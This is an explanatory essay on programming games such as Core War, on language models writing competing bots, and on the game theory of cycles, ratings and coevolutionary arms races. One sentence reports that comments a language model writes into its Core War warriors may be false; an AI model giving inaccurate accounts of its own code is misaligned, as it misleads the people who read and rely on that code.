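# Programs that compete against programs: self-play, population dynamics and what they mean for evaluating AI systems

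## Bots that play for their authors

In a programming game, entrants write programs that play each other. Programmers have held these contests since the 1960s, mostly for amusement and teaching. Since 2025, language models have increasingly written the entries. Researchers use the games to compare AI systems and to study how strategies change when each new program is written to counter an earlier one.

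*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) runs contests between language models, each of which writes a program to play for it. In one contest, two models each have a folder of code for a program that steers a snake around an 11-by-11 grid, where it has to find food and avoid the walls and the other snake. In each round, both models edit their code for a limited number of steps. A server then runs the two programs against each other 1,000 times, since chance can decide a single match, and the program with more wins takes the round. The server copies the match records into both folders, and editing resumes.

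The *bot* is the program that plays, and the *author* is whoever or whatever writes and revises it. The author cannot intervene during a match, so any reaction to the opponent has to be in the code beforehand. Some bots adapt within a match. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the winners of the international rock-paper-scissors competitions for programs kept a large set of predictors and counter-strategies and switched to whichever was working best. Unlike an author's revisions, which stay in the code, these adaptations end with the match.

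A bot's author may be a person or a language model with fixed weights, which reads the rules and match records and writes new code. In *OptiArena* (2026), for example, models edit existing strategy code over a limited number of feedback rounds. The author may also be an evolutionary search that uses a language model to mutate code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) give a model a program and tell it to make changes that could improve performance. A simulator scores the new program, and the search keeps it if it outscores the best program so far with similar behaviour. The model is not given the scores, so most of the improvement comes from selection. The border between model and search is gradual. Hennes and colleagues compare a model that writes a bot in one attempt, a model that may rewrite a losing bot up to ten times, and a full evolutionary search.

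When someone wants to credit a bot's result to a model, it matters whether the model wrote the bot alone or as part of a larger search. Kumar and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, in all their experiments. A program that the model wrote in one attempt beat, on average, 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents. A program from a 1,000-step search using the same model beat or tied 27.9% of them, though only this second figure includes ties.

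### Four programming games

The first programming game, Darwin, ran on an IBM mainframe at Bell Labs in 1961. It lasted a few weeks, until Robert Morris, one of its inventors, wrote a program that nobody could beat.

Core War followed in 1984. D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney designed it at the University of Western Ontario, and Dewdney introduced it to the public in his *Scientific American* column. Robocode, a duel between tanks, began as Mathew Nelson's personal project in late 2000. IBM released it in July 2001 to promote the Java programming language, and schools and universities still teach with it.

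MIT's Battlecode dates from 2001. Its founder, Arjun Narayanaswamy, recalls in The Tech's *Battlecode at 25* (2025) that the first edition drew more than 40 teams, whose programs played the Hawaiian board game konane. Later organisers turned it into a real-time strategy game, and more than 400 teams entered in 2025. The rules and the winning strategies change every year. A bot commands hundreds of units for some 2,000 turns, and Isaac Liao, a former winner, calls the game "too complicated to play manually" in MIT EECS's *Robot armies duke it out in Battlecode's epic on-screen battles*. The organisers also cap the computation per turn. According to Battlecode, contestants have historically not used machine learning because of that cap and the game's complexity.

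Halite ran for three months in 2016 and 2017 and had more than 1,600 finishers. *The Design and Implementation of Modern Online Programming Competitions*, by its creators Spector and Truell (2017), describes a cycle close to the one above. Authors uploaded source code, and servers compiled it, ran the matches and published replays, which let authors borrow each other's ideas. Authors could resubmit whenever they liked. One of Spector and Truell's rules for a good programming game is that it should be as hard as possible to solve perfectly, because a simple dominant strategy ends a competition, as one had ended Darwin.

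### The rules of Core War

Players call Core War bots *warriors* and write them in Redcode, a simplified assembly language. The warriors share one memory, the *core*, which typically has 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The core is circular, so the first cell follows the last. A simulator places the warriors at random and then executes one instruction from each in turn. Redcode refers to cells only by their distance from the current instruction, so a warrior has no information about its own position or its opponent's.

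The core does not separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponent's instructions or its own. A warrior usually attacks with DAT, an instruction that kills any process that reaches it. A process is a point of execution in the program. Every warrior starts with one and can add more with the SPL instruction, but its processes share its turns, so each of ten processes runs at a tenth of the speed. A warrior loses when its last process dies. If both warriors survive to the time limit, the match is a draw.

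Dewdney's Dwarf shows how little code a warrior needs. Its modern form has four instructions. The first adds 4 to a pointer, the second copies a DAT to the cell the pointer now points to, the third jumps back to the start, and the fourth is the DAT itself. Each copied DAT, or bomb, takes three turns, so a lap of the 8,000-cell core takes 2,000 bombs and 6,000 turns. Because 4 divides 8,000 evenly, the bombing returns to Dwarf's own DAT and misses its other three instructions.

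Dwarf is a *bomber*, which attacks blindly at regular intervals. A *scanner* probes the core until it finds foreign code and then attacks that spot. A *replicator* copies itself over and over and runs all the copies at once. Players also call these types stone, scissors and paper, because bombers tend to beat scanners, scanners tend to beat replicators, and replicators tend to beat bombers.

- Bombers tend to beat scanners. Scanners are long programs and make large targets, and Corewar Docs adds that every bomb lying in memory is a decoy for the scan.
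- Scanners tend to beat replicators. The players' guide *Strategy* describes the attack: SPL instructions first stun the copies, flooding them with useless processes, and DATs then finish them off.
- Replicators tend to beat bombers, since blind bombing seldom kills copies as fast as new ones appear.

These are tendencies. Replicators draw many of their matches, and some of the most successful warriors combine a bomber with another type.

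### Code compared with a neural network

The bots that made self-play famous, in games such as Go and StarCraft, were neural networks. A network encodes its strategy in many numerical weights, so nobody can simply read it. Hennes and colleagues give this as their main reason for having a language model write bots as Python functions, which people can read, check and debug. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, add that code allows formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given property.

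Reading a warrior's source code has its limits, though. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments a model writes into its warriors may be false. They also fitted a simple statistical model to predict, from source code alone, what share of human-written warriors a new warrior would beat or tie. It accounted for a respectable 46% of the variation, but the rest has to be found out by playing.

An author can also change a program a great deal in one edit, such as by replacing a bomber with a replicator between two rounds, whereas training changes a network's weights in many small steps. Even a tiny edit can have a large effect. Changing the 4 in Dwarf to a 3, which does not divide 8,000, makes the warrior bomb its own copying instruction near the end of the first lap and die.

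Finally, a coded bot usually takes little compute to run. Spector and Truell designed Halite with this in mind because a contest may need millions of games, and one user's version of the game reached 20,000 turns a second. Writing a bot can also require few games, whereas Hennes and colleagues note that training a network to play well against a set of opponents often takes millions or billions of simulated ones. But testing can still take a lot of compute. To evaluate a single warrior, Kumar and colleagues ran it against 317 human-written warriors for up to 80,000 steps each, and they had to scale back some experiments because of the expense.

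### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A two-player game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss. If u(a, b) is the payoff to bot a against bot b, then u(b, a) = −u(a, b). A duel with one winner and one loser is zero-sum. The prisoner's dilemma, which programs played in Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, is not, because both players can gain by cooperating. Games with more than two players also allow cooperation. Up to six bots share a map in Halite, and in the last weeks of the contest authors found that bots that never attacked first did well when they met each other, because each could use its strength against the rest.

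A *payoff table* lists the result of every pairing. The one below leaves out draws and uses numbers invented to follow the Core War pattern. Each entry is the share of matches the bot on the left wins against the bot at the top.

| | Bomber | Scanner | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bomber** | 50% | 73% | 40% |
| **Scanner** | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| **Replicator** | 60% | 27% | 50% |

Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1 turns a win rate into a zero-sum payoff. The bomber's payoff against the scanner is then 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The scanner's payoff against the replicator is also 0.46, and the replicator's against the bomber is 0.20.

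A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mix of opponents. The replicator is the best response to the bomber. If the opponent is a bomber half the time and a scanner the other half, the replicator wins 43.5% of its matches and the bomber wins 61.5%, so the bomber becomes the best response.

A *mixed strategy* picks among bots at random with fixed probabilities. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed, from which no player gains by changing alone. With these three bots, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each bot with a probability proportional to the payoff margin between the other two. That margin is 0.46 for the bomber, 0.20 for the scanner and 0.46 for the replicator, so the probabilities are about 41%, 18% and 41%. Each of the three bots wins half its matches against that mixture, so neither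 player gains by switching.

An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is safe, but not necessarily good at winning. Hennes and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws as a test for this reason. Uniformly random throws are an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but they win nothing on average against a bot that always throws rock.

### Pools, self-play and ratings

The *pool* is the set of opponents against which an author trains a bot or an organiser rates it. It can be fixed, like the 43 competition bots that Hennes and colleagues use for testing in rock-paper-scissors, or it can grow. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a model's code joins the pool once its win rate passes 60%. Which bots are in the pool affects the scores. For example, some Core War warriors detect when they are fighting a copy of themselves, and one copy then kills itself so that the other records only wins.

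*Self-play* means improving a player through matches against itself, its earlier versions or players derived from it. With coded bots, this can be as simple as keeping old versions and testing each new one against them. The term also covers a kind of training in which a language model sets itself problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Kumar and colleagues suggest why the two share a name: in the abstract, self-play is one agent acting in an environment that another agent generates. But this kind of training involves no opposing program to beat, and it changes the model's weights. In a programming game, bots play each other, and the model that writes them can improve their code while its own weights stay fixed.

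Organisers usually condense the results of many matches into one number for each player. The commonest is the *Elo rating*, which turns a rating lead of d points into a predicted result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no draws, the expected score is the chance of winning. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The formula also converts win rates into rating leads, and a 73% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 173 points. On that basis the bomber should stand 173 points above the scanner, and the scanner 173 above the replicator. The bomber would then lead the replicator by 346 points and win 88% of their matches, but in the table it wins 40%.

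## Cycles, in which every strategy loses to another

Ratings fail for the bomber, the scanner and the replicator because the three form a *cycle*, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Most games mix cycles with real differences in strength. The proportion of each matters to anyone who improves bots by playing them against each other, because in a cycle a new bot can beat the old one without being better in general.

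### Transitive and cyclic games

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines the two extremes exactly. It describes a game by a function φ(v, w), the margin by which bot v beats bot w, where φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). The margin can be v's chance of winning minus one half, or the *log-odds*, which is the natural logarithm of v's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. A 50% win rate gives log-odds of 0, 60% gives 0.4 and 73% gives 1.0.

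A game is *transitive* if each bot has a strength f such that, for every pair,

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The bot with the highest f then has the biggest margin against every opponent, so the choice of training opponent doesn't matter. Elo ratings assume that the log-odds of winning are transitive in this sense.

A game is *cyclic* if every bot's margins average out to zero over all opponents:

∫ φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every v

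In a finite pool, this means that each row of the table sums to zero, so a bot's total gains against some opponents equal its total losses against others. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic, and so is the *disc game*, in which strategies are points in a disc and v beats w if w lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from v. Every point except the centre beats half the disc and loses to the other half.

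### Splitting a table of results

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to separate the two for a finite table. It converts the win rates to log-odds, then takes each bot's strength to be the average of its row, counting 0 for the match against itself. The differences in strength make up the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

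The bomber scores 0 against itself, 1.0 against the scanner and −0.4 against the replicator, an average of 0.2. The scanner's row (−1.0, 0, 1.0) averages 0, and the replicator's (0.4, −1.0, 0) averages −0.2.

| Pairing | Win rate of the first | Log-odds | Difference in strength | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber against scanner | 73% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Scanner against replicator | 73% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
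| Replicator against bomber | 60% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The remainder is a pure cycle of 0.8. The bomber has the highest strength, 0.4 above the replicator's. Based on strength alone, it should win 60% of their matches, but it loses 60%.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the whole. The squared log-odds of the three pairings sum to 2.16, of which the strengths contribute 0.24 and the cycle 1.92. A single score per bot therefore accounts for only 11% of that total.

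Ratings can fit a table perfectly only if the log-odds around every triangle of players add up to zero. Here they add up to 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, or 0.8 for each of the three pairings.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the split to the preferences used in aligning language models and proves that the split is unique. Averaging over all opponents cancels the cyclic part, so only one set of strength differences is possible. The cyclic part has far more dimensions than the strengths, however. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) counts m(m − 1)/2 independent results in a table of m players, which give the table that many dimensions, and (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 of them are cyclic. For 100 players, 4,851 of the 4,950 dimensions are cyclic, and the other 99 describe strengths.

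Cycles also occur between serious programs in games that people regard as mostly transitive. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* describes a cycle in Go among two variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another program, Zen. One variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which proposes moves. The value variant beat the policy variant 70% of the time, the policy variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

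A large cyclic part does not prove that a cycle exists. In everyday usage, results are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. The definition above is stricter, because the margins must also add up. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that results can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and that B beats C 95% of the time. There is no cycle, since A beats everyone. But the row averages give B a strength of 0.91 and A only 0.13, and they leave a cyclic part of 0.98, more than among the Core War bots. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) explains that such splits can go wrong because who beats whom depends only on the sign of each margin, which the parts need not preserve.

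The split also depends on which bots are in the pool. Adding an exact copy of the scanner to the Core War table doubles the bomber's strength to 0.4, although no bot has changed. Leaving out the replicator hides the cycle, and the bomber then looks simply better than the scanner. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that it is always possible that a seemingly inferior bot belongs to a cycle only partly represented in the pool.

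### Why training against the latest opponent goes in circles

In the simplest form of self-play, an author writes a bot to beat the latest one, then another to beat that, and so on. Updating the opponent makes improvements easier to detect. Against a bot 800 Elo points weaker, a 100-point improvement raises the win rate only from 99.0% to 99.4%, while against an equal opponent it raises the win rate from 50% to 64%.

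In a transitive game this works. If each new bot beats its predecessor, it has a higher strength, so it also beats all the earlier ones. With the three Core War bots, the same procedure goes as follows:

1. The author starts with the scanner. The best response is the bomber, which wins 73% of the matches.
2. The best response to the bomber is the replicator, which wins 60%.
3. The best response to the replicator is the scanner, which wins 73%.
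4. The author is back at the scanner, and the next round repeats the first.

Each new bot beats the latest opponent, but in the second step the author replaces the bomber with the replicator, whose strength is 0.4 lower. The cycle adds 0.8 in the replicator's favour, so the replicator still wins by 0.4. The author sees only this net margin and cannot tell from it whether strength rose or fell. To escape the cycle, the author needs a bot strong enough to outweigh it, such as one that beats all three.

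The same argument applies to any finite set of bots in which each loses to at least one other. The author can always find a bot that beats the latest one, so there is never a reason to stop. Because the set is finite, some bot must eventually reappear. If the author always responds to a given bot with the same counter, the sequence then repeats forever. The first repeat can take a very long time to occur, since the number of possible programs is enormous. In the disc game it takes four steps, because each best response lies a quarter turn clockwise from the previous bot.

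### Learning rules that orbit the equilibrium

Even players who adjust gradually, instead of jumping straight to a best response, can fail to settle at the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove this for a large family of gradual rules in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*.

This family is called "follow the regularized leader". For each strategy, a player keeps a running total of what that strategy would have earned against the opponent's mixes so far. The player then chooses the mix with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which is usually smaller for mixes that spread probability over all strategies. Each choice of penalty gives a different learning rule. With an entropy penalty, the probability of a strategy is proportional to the exponential of its total, a rule called *multiplicative weights*. The family also includes forms of gradient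 descent and the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, which are unrelated to Core War's replicators.

For almost every starting point, the theorem states, the players' mixes return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The players therefore keep circling and never converge. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Two players play a zero-sum game with a fixed, finite list of strategies.
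- The game has an equilibrium in which both players use every strategy with some probability. The three Core War bots meet this condition.
- Both players adjust continuously, and they take into account what every strategy would have earned, including those they hardly use.
- The penalty is continuous, strictly convex and smooth. The two players may use different penalties.

The proof depends on a quantity that stays constant during play and roughly measures how far the two players together are from equilibrium. An equilibrium mix that uses every strategy earns the same whatever the opponent does. So a player who is earning more than the equilibrium payoff moves away from equilibrium while the other moves towards it at the same rate, and the total distance never shrinks. The motion also preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points, plotted by the differences between the running totals,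 can change shape but cannot contract to a point. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that bounded, volume-preserving motion keeps returning to its starting region.

The time average, by contrast, approaches the equilibrium. The proof uses *regret*, the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned on average and what the player earned. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t. For multiplicative weights with three strategies, the constant is ln 3, or about 1.1, so after 100 units of time regret is at most 0.011, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In a zero-sum game, as both players' regret approaches zero, their average mixes approach equilibrium. An opponent may still be able to exploit the mix a player uses at any given moment, even when the player's average mix over the whole run is almost impossible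 to exploit.

If no equilibrium uses every strategy, and the penalty meets a somewhat stronger condition, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out and the players keep circling among the rest. Adding a hopeless fourth bot to the Core War table would therefore not stop the circling. Play is certain to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each player uses just one strategy.

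The theorem does not cover learning in discrete steps. It also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it does not cover authors who keep inventing new bots. But it shows that gradual adjustment alone does not prevent cycles.

### Stone, paper and scissors in Core War

Core War players call the three types stone, scissors and paper, which form such a cycle. The players' guide *Strategy* opens with a line about stone, paper and scissors from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *My First Corewar Book* counts scanners as scissors, along with vampires, which divert an opponent's processes into a trap.

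Players also mention exceptions to the pattern. *Replicator Warriors* calls paper a formidable opponent for a stone with a single process, so stones with several processes may do better. *My First Corewar Book* says that stones were ineffective against paper until one player's work changed that.

Hybrid warriors, which *Paper - Stone - Scissors Trilogy* lists as a separate category, make the cycle even less clear-cut. *Strategy* describes warriors with up to three stages. Some start with a very fast scan, which may hit the opponent before it has finished setting up, and then switch to another method.

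One type can still lead a ranking for a while in a cycle. The Core War website publishes a very short scissors program that once led its rivals by 20 points. If most entrants are replicators, a scanner can come first even though every bomber beats it.

All this comes from players' experience rather than a table of measured results. However, Kumar and colleagues did measure cycles of three among warriors they evolved with a language model.

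### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles, which can stall self-play, are more common at some levels of skill than at others. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, in which height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, widest at low to middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play. They argue that people enjoy games in which practice helps and different styles counter one another, and that style matters less as players get stronger.

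Part of the case is a proof that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through their moves while both can still win or lose. Then for any table of wins and losses among 2ⁿ players, the game contains strategies that produce that table. Each strategy first signals an identity number through its moves and reads its opponent's number. It then looks up which of them should win, and both play to produce that result. In Go, each player can fill one half of the board in an order that encodes about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 players. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move ends the game.

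People are unlikely to play this way, but some Core War warriors also base the result on identity, by recognising their own copies and letting one of them win. Strategies that follow the table are weak players in general, since they lose on purpose whenever it requires them to. The proof therefore doesn't show how common cycles are among strategies that try to win.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested nine games. Eight were board games, most of them small: Hex on a 3-by-3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses. For each board game, they generated 2,000 players from standard search algorithms, varying the random seed and how far ahead the players looked. They had every pair play twice, with each player going first once, and removed duplicates, which left about 1,000 players per game. The ninth game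 was StarCraft II, for which they used the results of 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

They then sorted the players into groups by *Nash clustering*. This method computes an equilibrium over the whole table and puts every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first group. It then removes that group and repeats the process on the remaining strategies until none are left. Earlier groups are more skilled, and a larger group indicates more cycling. The three Core War bots would form a single group.

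All nine games showed the expected shape, with the largest groups at middle skill levels, but several games designed by theorists did not. In Colonel Blotto, for example, where both players simultaneously divide their troops among several fields, the groups kept growing as skill increased. Stronger players have to choose at random among more ways of arranging the same troops, so that opponents cannot predict their choice.

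The result depends a good deal on which strategies the researchers sampled. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so 1,000 players are a tiny selection. Of the 2,000 players generated for each board game, 900 were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues included them to make sure they found the lower half of the spinning top. For StarCraft II, they acknowledge that the shape reflects how AlphaStar trained its agents. The earliest agents lose to almost every other agent because all the later ones learned to beat them.

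The spinning-top shape can even appear in random data. Czarnecki and colleagues built artificial tables by drawing each player's strength from a bell curve and adding random noise to every pairing. The shape appears in these tables because most players are close to average strength, and cycles form more easily where players are crowded together. A bulge in the middle may therefore partly reflect how the sampled players' strengths are distributed.

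Czarnecki and colleagues also used a test on tic-tac-toe that avoids the sampling problem. They calculated how many bits players can exchange through their moves if they must play well once they can see the end of the game. Players who look further ahead have fewer moves left for signalling, so the guaranteed length of cycles drops rapidly. This supports the narrowing at high skill, but only for one very simple game and only through a lower bound on cycle length.

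Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that the original test used only artificial players, whose styles may be quite different from people's. They used more than one billion human chess games from two online servers and measured cycling both by Nash clustering and by counting cycles of three. They found the same shape, with the most cycling at the most common ratings, between about 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

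Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that cycles make it harder for players at those ratings to improve. But a crowded rating band also has more players who can form cycles, as in the random tables, so the fact that the two peaks coincide doesn't show which explanation is right. The shape does appear in the human data, so it doesn't come only from artificial players or from players who are trying to lose.

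It is less clear whether the hypothesis holds for programming games. In chess, xiangqi and the eight board games, players take turns and see the whole position. Every such game has a perfect strategy that at least breaks even against any opponent when the players swap sides, so no cycle can include it. Core War has no such guarantee, because authors commit to a program before they know what it will face, as players do in rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto. Of the tested games that showed the shape, only StarCraft II involves comparable uncertainty about the opponent's plans, and its sample was the least controlled.

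## Arms races between successive programs

In an *arms race*, each side keeps adapting to the other's latest changes. In a programming game, an author writes a bot that beats the current champion, a rival writes one that beats that bot, and so on. In self-play, a single author works on both sides. The later bots in an arms race are sometimes, but not always, stronger in general than the earlier ones.

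In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described four possible outcomes of an arms race in nature. One side may drive the other to extinction. One side may reach its own optimum and keep the other from reaching one. Both may get stuck where no small change helps. Or the race may go on forever, with both sides abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) apply these categories to simulated robots in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, and report that the first experiments with competing robots consistently led to the last outcome after some initial progress.

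Whether a new bot counts as better depends on which opponents it faces. *Local progress* means doing better against current opponents, *historical progress* means doing better against earlier opponents from the same race, and *global progress* means doing better against all possible opponents, including those the race never produced. An author who tests each new bot only against the latest rival selects for local progress, which may or may not bring historical or global progress.

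### The Red Queen effect

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species have to keep evolving merely to hold their own against competitors that evolve too. This is known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

Under the *Red Queen effect*, competing programs may both improve while the score between them stays flat. Suppose two authors start with equally strong bots and each add 100 Elo points in every round. Their current bots would still win half their matches against each other, even though after ten rounds either author's newest bot would beat the other's first bot 99.7% of the time. The score would also stay at 50% if both authors switched together from scanner to bomber to replicator and back, or if neither changed their code.

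A score that swings up and down is no easier to interpret. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), an attacker that learns to vary its units faces a team of learning defenders, and the defenders' survival time rises and falls. According to the paper, each dip probably marks a new attack and each recovery a new defence. When one side stopped adapting, the other's strategies soon stopped developing, so the two sides do respond to each other. But survival time would also rise and fall if the two sides were cycling through the same strategies.

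Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better test in 1995, in which the current champion plays opponents from every earlier generation. Nolfi and Floreano extended this in 1998 to a *master tournament*, in which every champion of one side meets every champion of the other, including later ones. For 500 generations, this requires 250,000 pairings. Miconi and Channon used only every tenth champion in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, so they needed about 2,500.

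Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of creatures against each other. The creatures were made of jointed blocks and fought over a cube. In the table of results, a setback appears wherever a champion loses to an opponent that its ancestor beat. In one run, nearly all the champions of one population after about generation 120 had similar patterns of wins and losses. Miconi and Channon take this as a sign that evolution had settled on one type of creature and was only fine-tuning it.

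Even a perfect master tournament measures only historical progress, because all the opponents come from the same arms race. To estimate global progress, researchers need opponents from outside it, such as the champions of independent runs.

### An arms race that produced better programs

A *sorting network* is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any input in as few steps as possible. For 16 numbers, people cut the record from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to evolve such networks on a computer.

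Hillis began with a population of 65,536 networks. The program scored each network by the share of random test inputs it sorted correctly, and bred the next generation from the better half. The best resulting network had 65 steps. The runs usually stalled, partly because almost every network soon passed most of the tests, so the scores gave little information about which networks were better.

Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. He added a second population, the *parasites*, each of which was a set of 10 to 20 inputs. A parasite scored a point for every input that the network it faced failed to sort. Whenever many networks shared a flaw, inputs that exposed it spread, and those networks became less common. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 steps, four fewer than before and one more than the record.

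Sorting is an unusually favourable case. Anyone can measure success outside the race by counting a network's steps and checking whether it sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones. A network that sorts all of these will sort any input. Core War has no such outside measure. A correct sorting network also passes every possible test, so it cannot be part of a cycle. And Hillis started all the networks with the same 32 steps, which most of the best known designs share.

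### How arms races fail

*Cycling* does not require a complicated game. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, demonstrated it with simple games between numbers, and a similar game can be set up as follows. Each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare the position in which their numbers are closest, and the larger number there wins. Take the players A = (1, 6), B = (4, 5) and C = (2, 4):

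- A beats B, by 6 to 5 in the second position.
- B beats C, by 5 to 4 in the second position.
- C beats A, by 2 to 1 in the first position.

An author who starts with B and always switches to a player that beats the latest one can move to A, then to C, and then back to B. If the sum of a player's two numbers measures its quality, quality falls from 9 to 7 to 6 before the author returns to B. Watson and Pollack distinguish perceived performance, which here is winning each match, from performance on an external measure, which here is the sum.

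Simione and Nolfi (2019) call cycling the most common outcome of earlier experiments in competitive evolution. It also occurs when one language model sets problems and another learns to solve them. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), if the training method enforces variety only within the current batch of problems, the problem-setter returns to earlier kinds of problem in later rounds.

One problem is that each program adjusts to an opponent that is also changing. *DARC* (2026) proves, for a simple model of a problem-setter and a solver, that an update that raises the setter's current score can lower its next one. Suppose the setter scores highest when its problems match the solver's level. If the solver is at level 10 and the problems are at level 11, the setter gains by making them slightly easier. But if the solver meanwhile reaches level 12, the setter should have made them harder.

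*Forgetting* means that a new bot loses to an old opponent that its predecessors could beat. Suppose a warrior has a few instructions that protect it from scanners, and then meets only replicators for several rounds. The protection uses up turns and doesn't help against replicators, so the author deletes it, and the next scanner beats the warrior. This can happen even if the game has no cycle. A warrior that beats both types may well exist, but an author who sees only replicators has no reason to keep it.

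*Over-specialisation* means refining a bot against the opponents it faces in ways that worsen its results against others. A programmer whose bomber keeps meeting the same replicator might set the bombing interval to match the distance between that replicator's copies. A replicator that spaces its copies differently could then escape. Kumar and colleagues' single-round warriors, each evolved against one opponent, were specialists in this sense. Even a generally good strategy can have a narrow weakness. One of Nolfi and Pagliuca's simulated predators was effective against most prey, but one prey robot could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth.

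The fourth failure is *loss of signal*, or disengagement, which happens when one side always wins. If ten candidate bots each lose all 1,000 of their matches, they have the same score, and the author can only guess which one to develop. Hillis's first runs had a milder form of the problem, because nearly all the networks passed nearly all the tests.

Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, ran into severe loss of signal when they counted only wins and losses between two populations. They solved this by playing two members of the same population against a common opponent and comparing the margins. Even if both lose, the one that loses less badly counts as the winner. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) instead restrains the stronger side by making the parasites less virulent, and its experiments suggest this can help evolve sorting networks.

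### The hall of fame

In 1997 Rosin and Belew proposed a remedy for cycling and forgetting. The search keeps the champions of all earlier generations in a *hall of fame* and tests each new candidate against a random sample of them. In the number game, C and (5, 7) both beat A, so an author who has to beat only A may choose either. An author who also has to beat B needs a player such as (5, 7), because C loses to B.

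The drawback is that the latest champion counts for less as the hall grows, making up a tenth of a hall with ten members but only a hundredth of a hall with a hundred. Miconi and Channon call this *ossification*, because selection becomes tailored to the history of one run. They cite an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. Those evolved with it were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some of the more complex settings they lost to those evolved without it, so more historical progress had come with less global progress.

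Nolfi and Pagliuca later compared the hall of fame with three other methods on a similar task, running each method ten times for 75 billion simulation steps. All four methods led to global progress in the long run, but with the hall of fame the robots sometimes got worse along the way.

The most successful method, which Nolfi and Pagliuca call Generalist, maintains 80 predators and 80 prey and keeps no archive. Every 20 generations it copies ten robots on each side and trains the copies against ten strong opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, most of which they have not trained against, and keeps a copy only if it outperforms one of the existing robots. This was the only method that improved the robots steadily from one phase of the run to the next.

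Nolfi and Pagliuca also played the champions of all four methods against each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where faster catches score higher, the hall-of-fame predators averaged 0.28 and the Generalist predators 0.57. Predators from a third method, in which ten separate populations contributed to one hall of fame, scored 0.42. In this task, more varied opponents helped, but testing each change on unfamiliar opponents helped more. Nolfi and Pagliuca leave open whether the same holds in other kinds of competition.

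### Digital Red Queen

Kumar and colleagues brought these ideas to Core War with a method they call Digital Red Queen. They describe it as a deliberately minimal version of earlier self-play methods. It works as follows:

1. Start with a warrior w₀, written by a person or by a language model.
2. In round t, search for the warrior that scores highest in a core it shares with the earlier champions, w₀ to wₜ₋₁.
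3. Add the winner to the list as wₜ, leave it unchanged from then on, and begin the next round.

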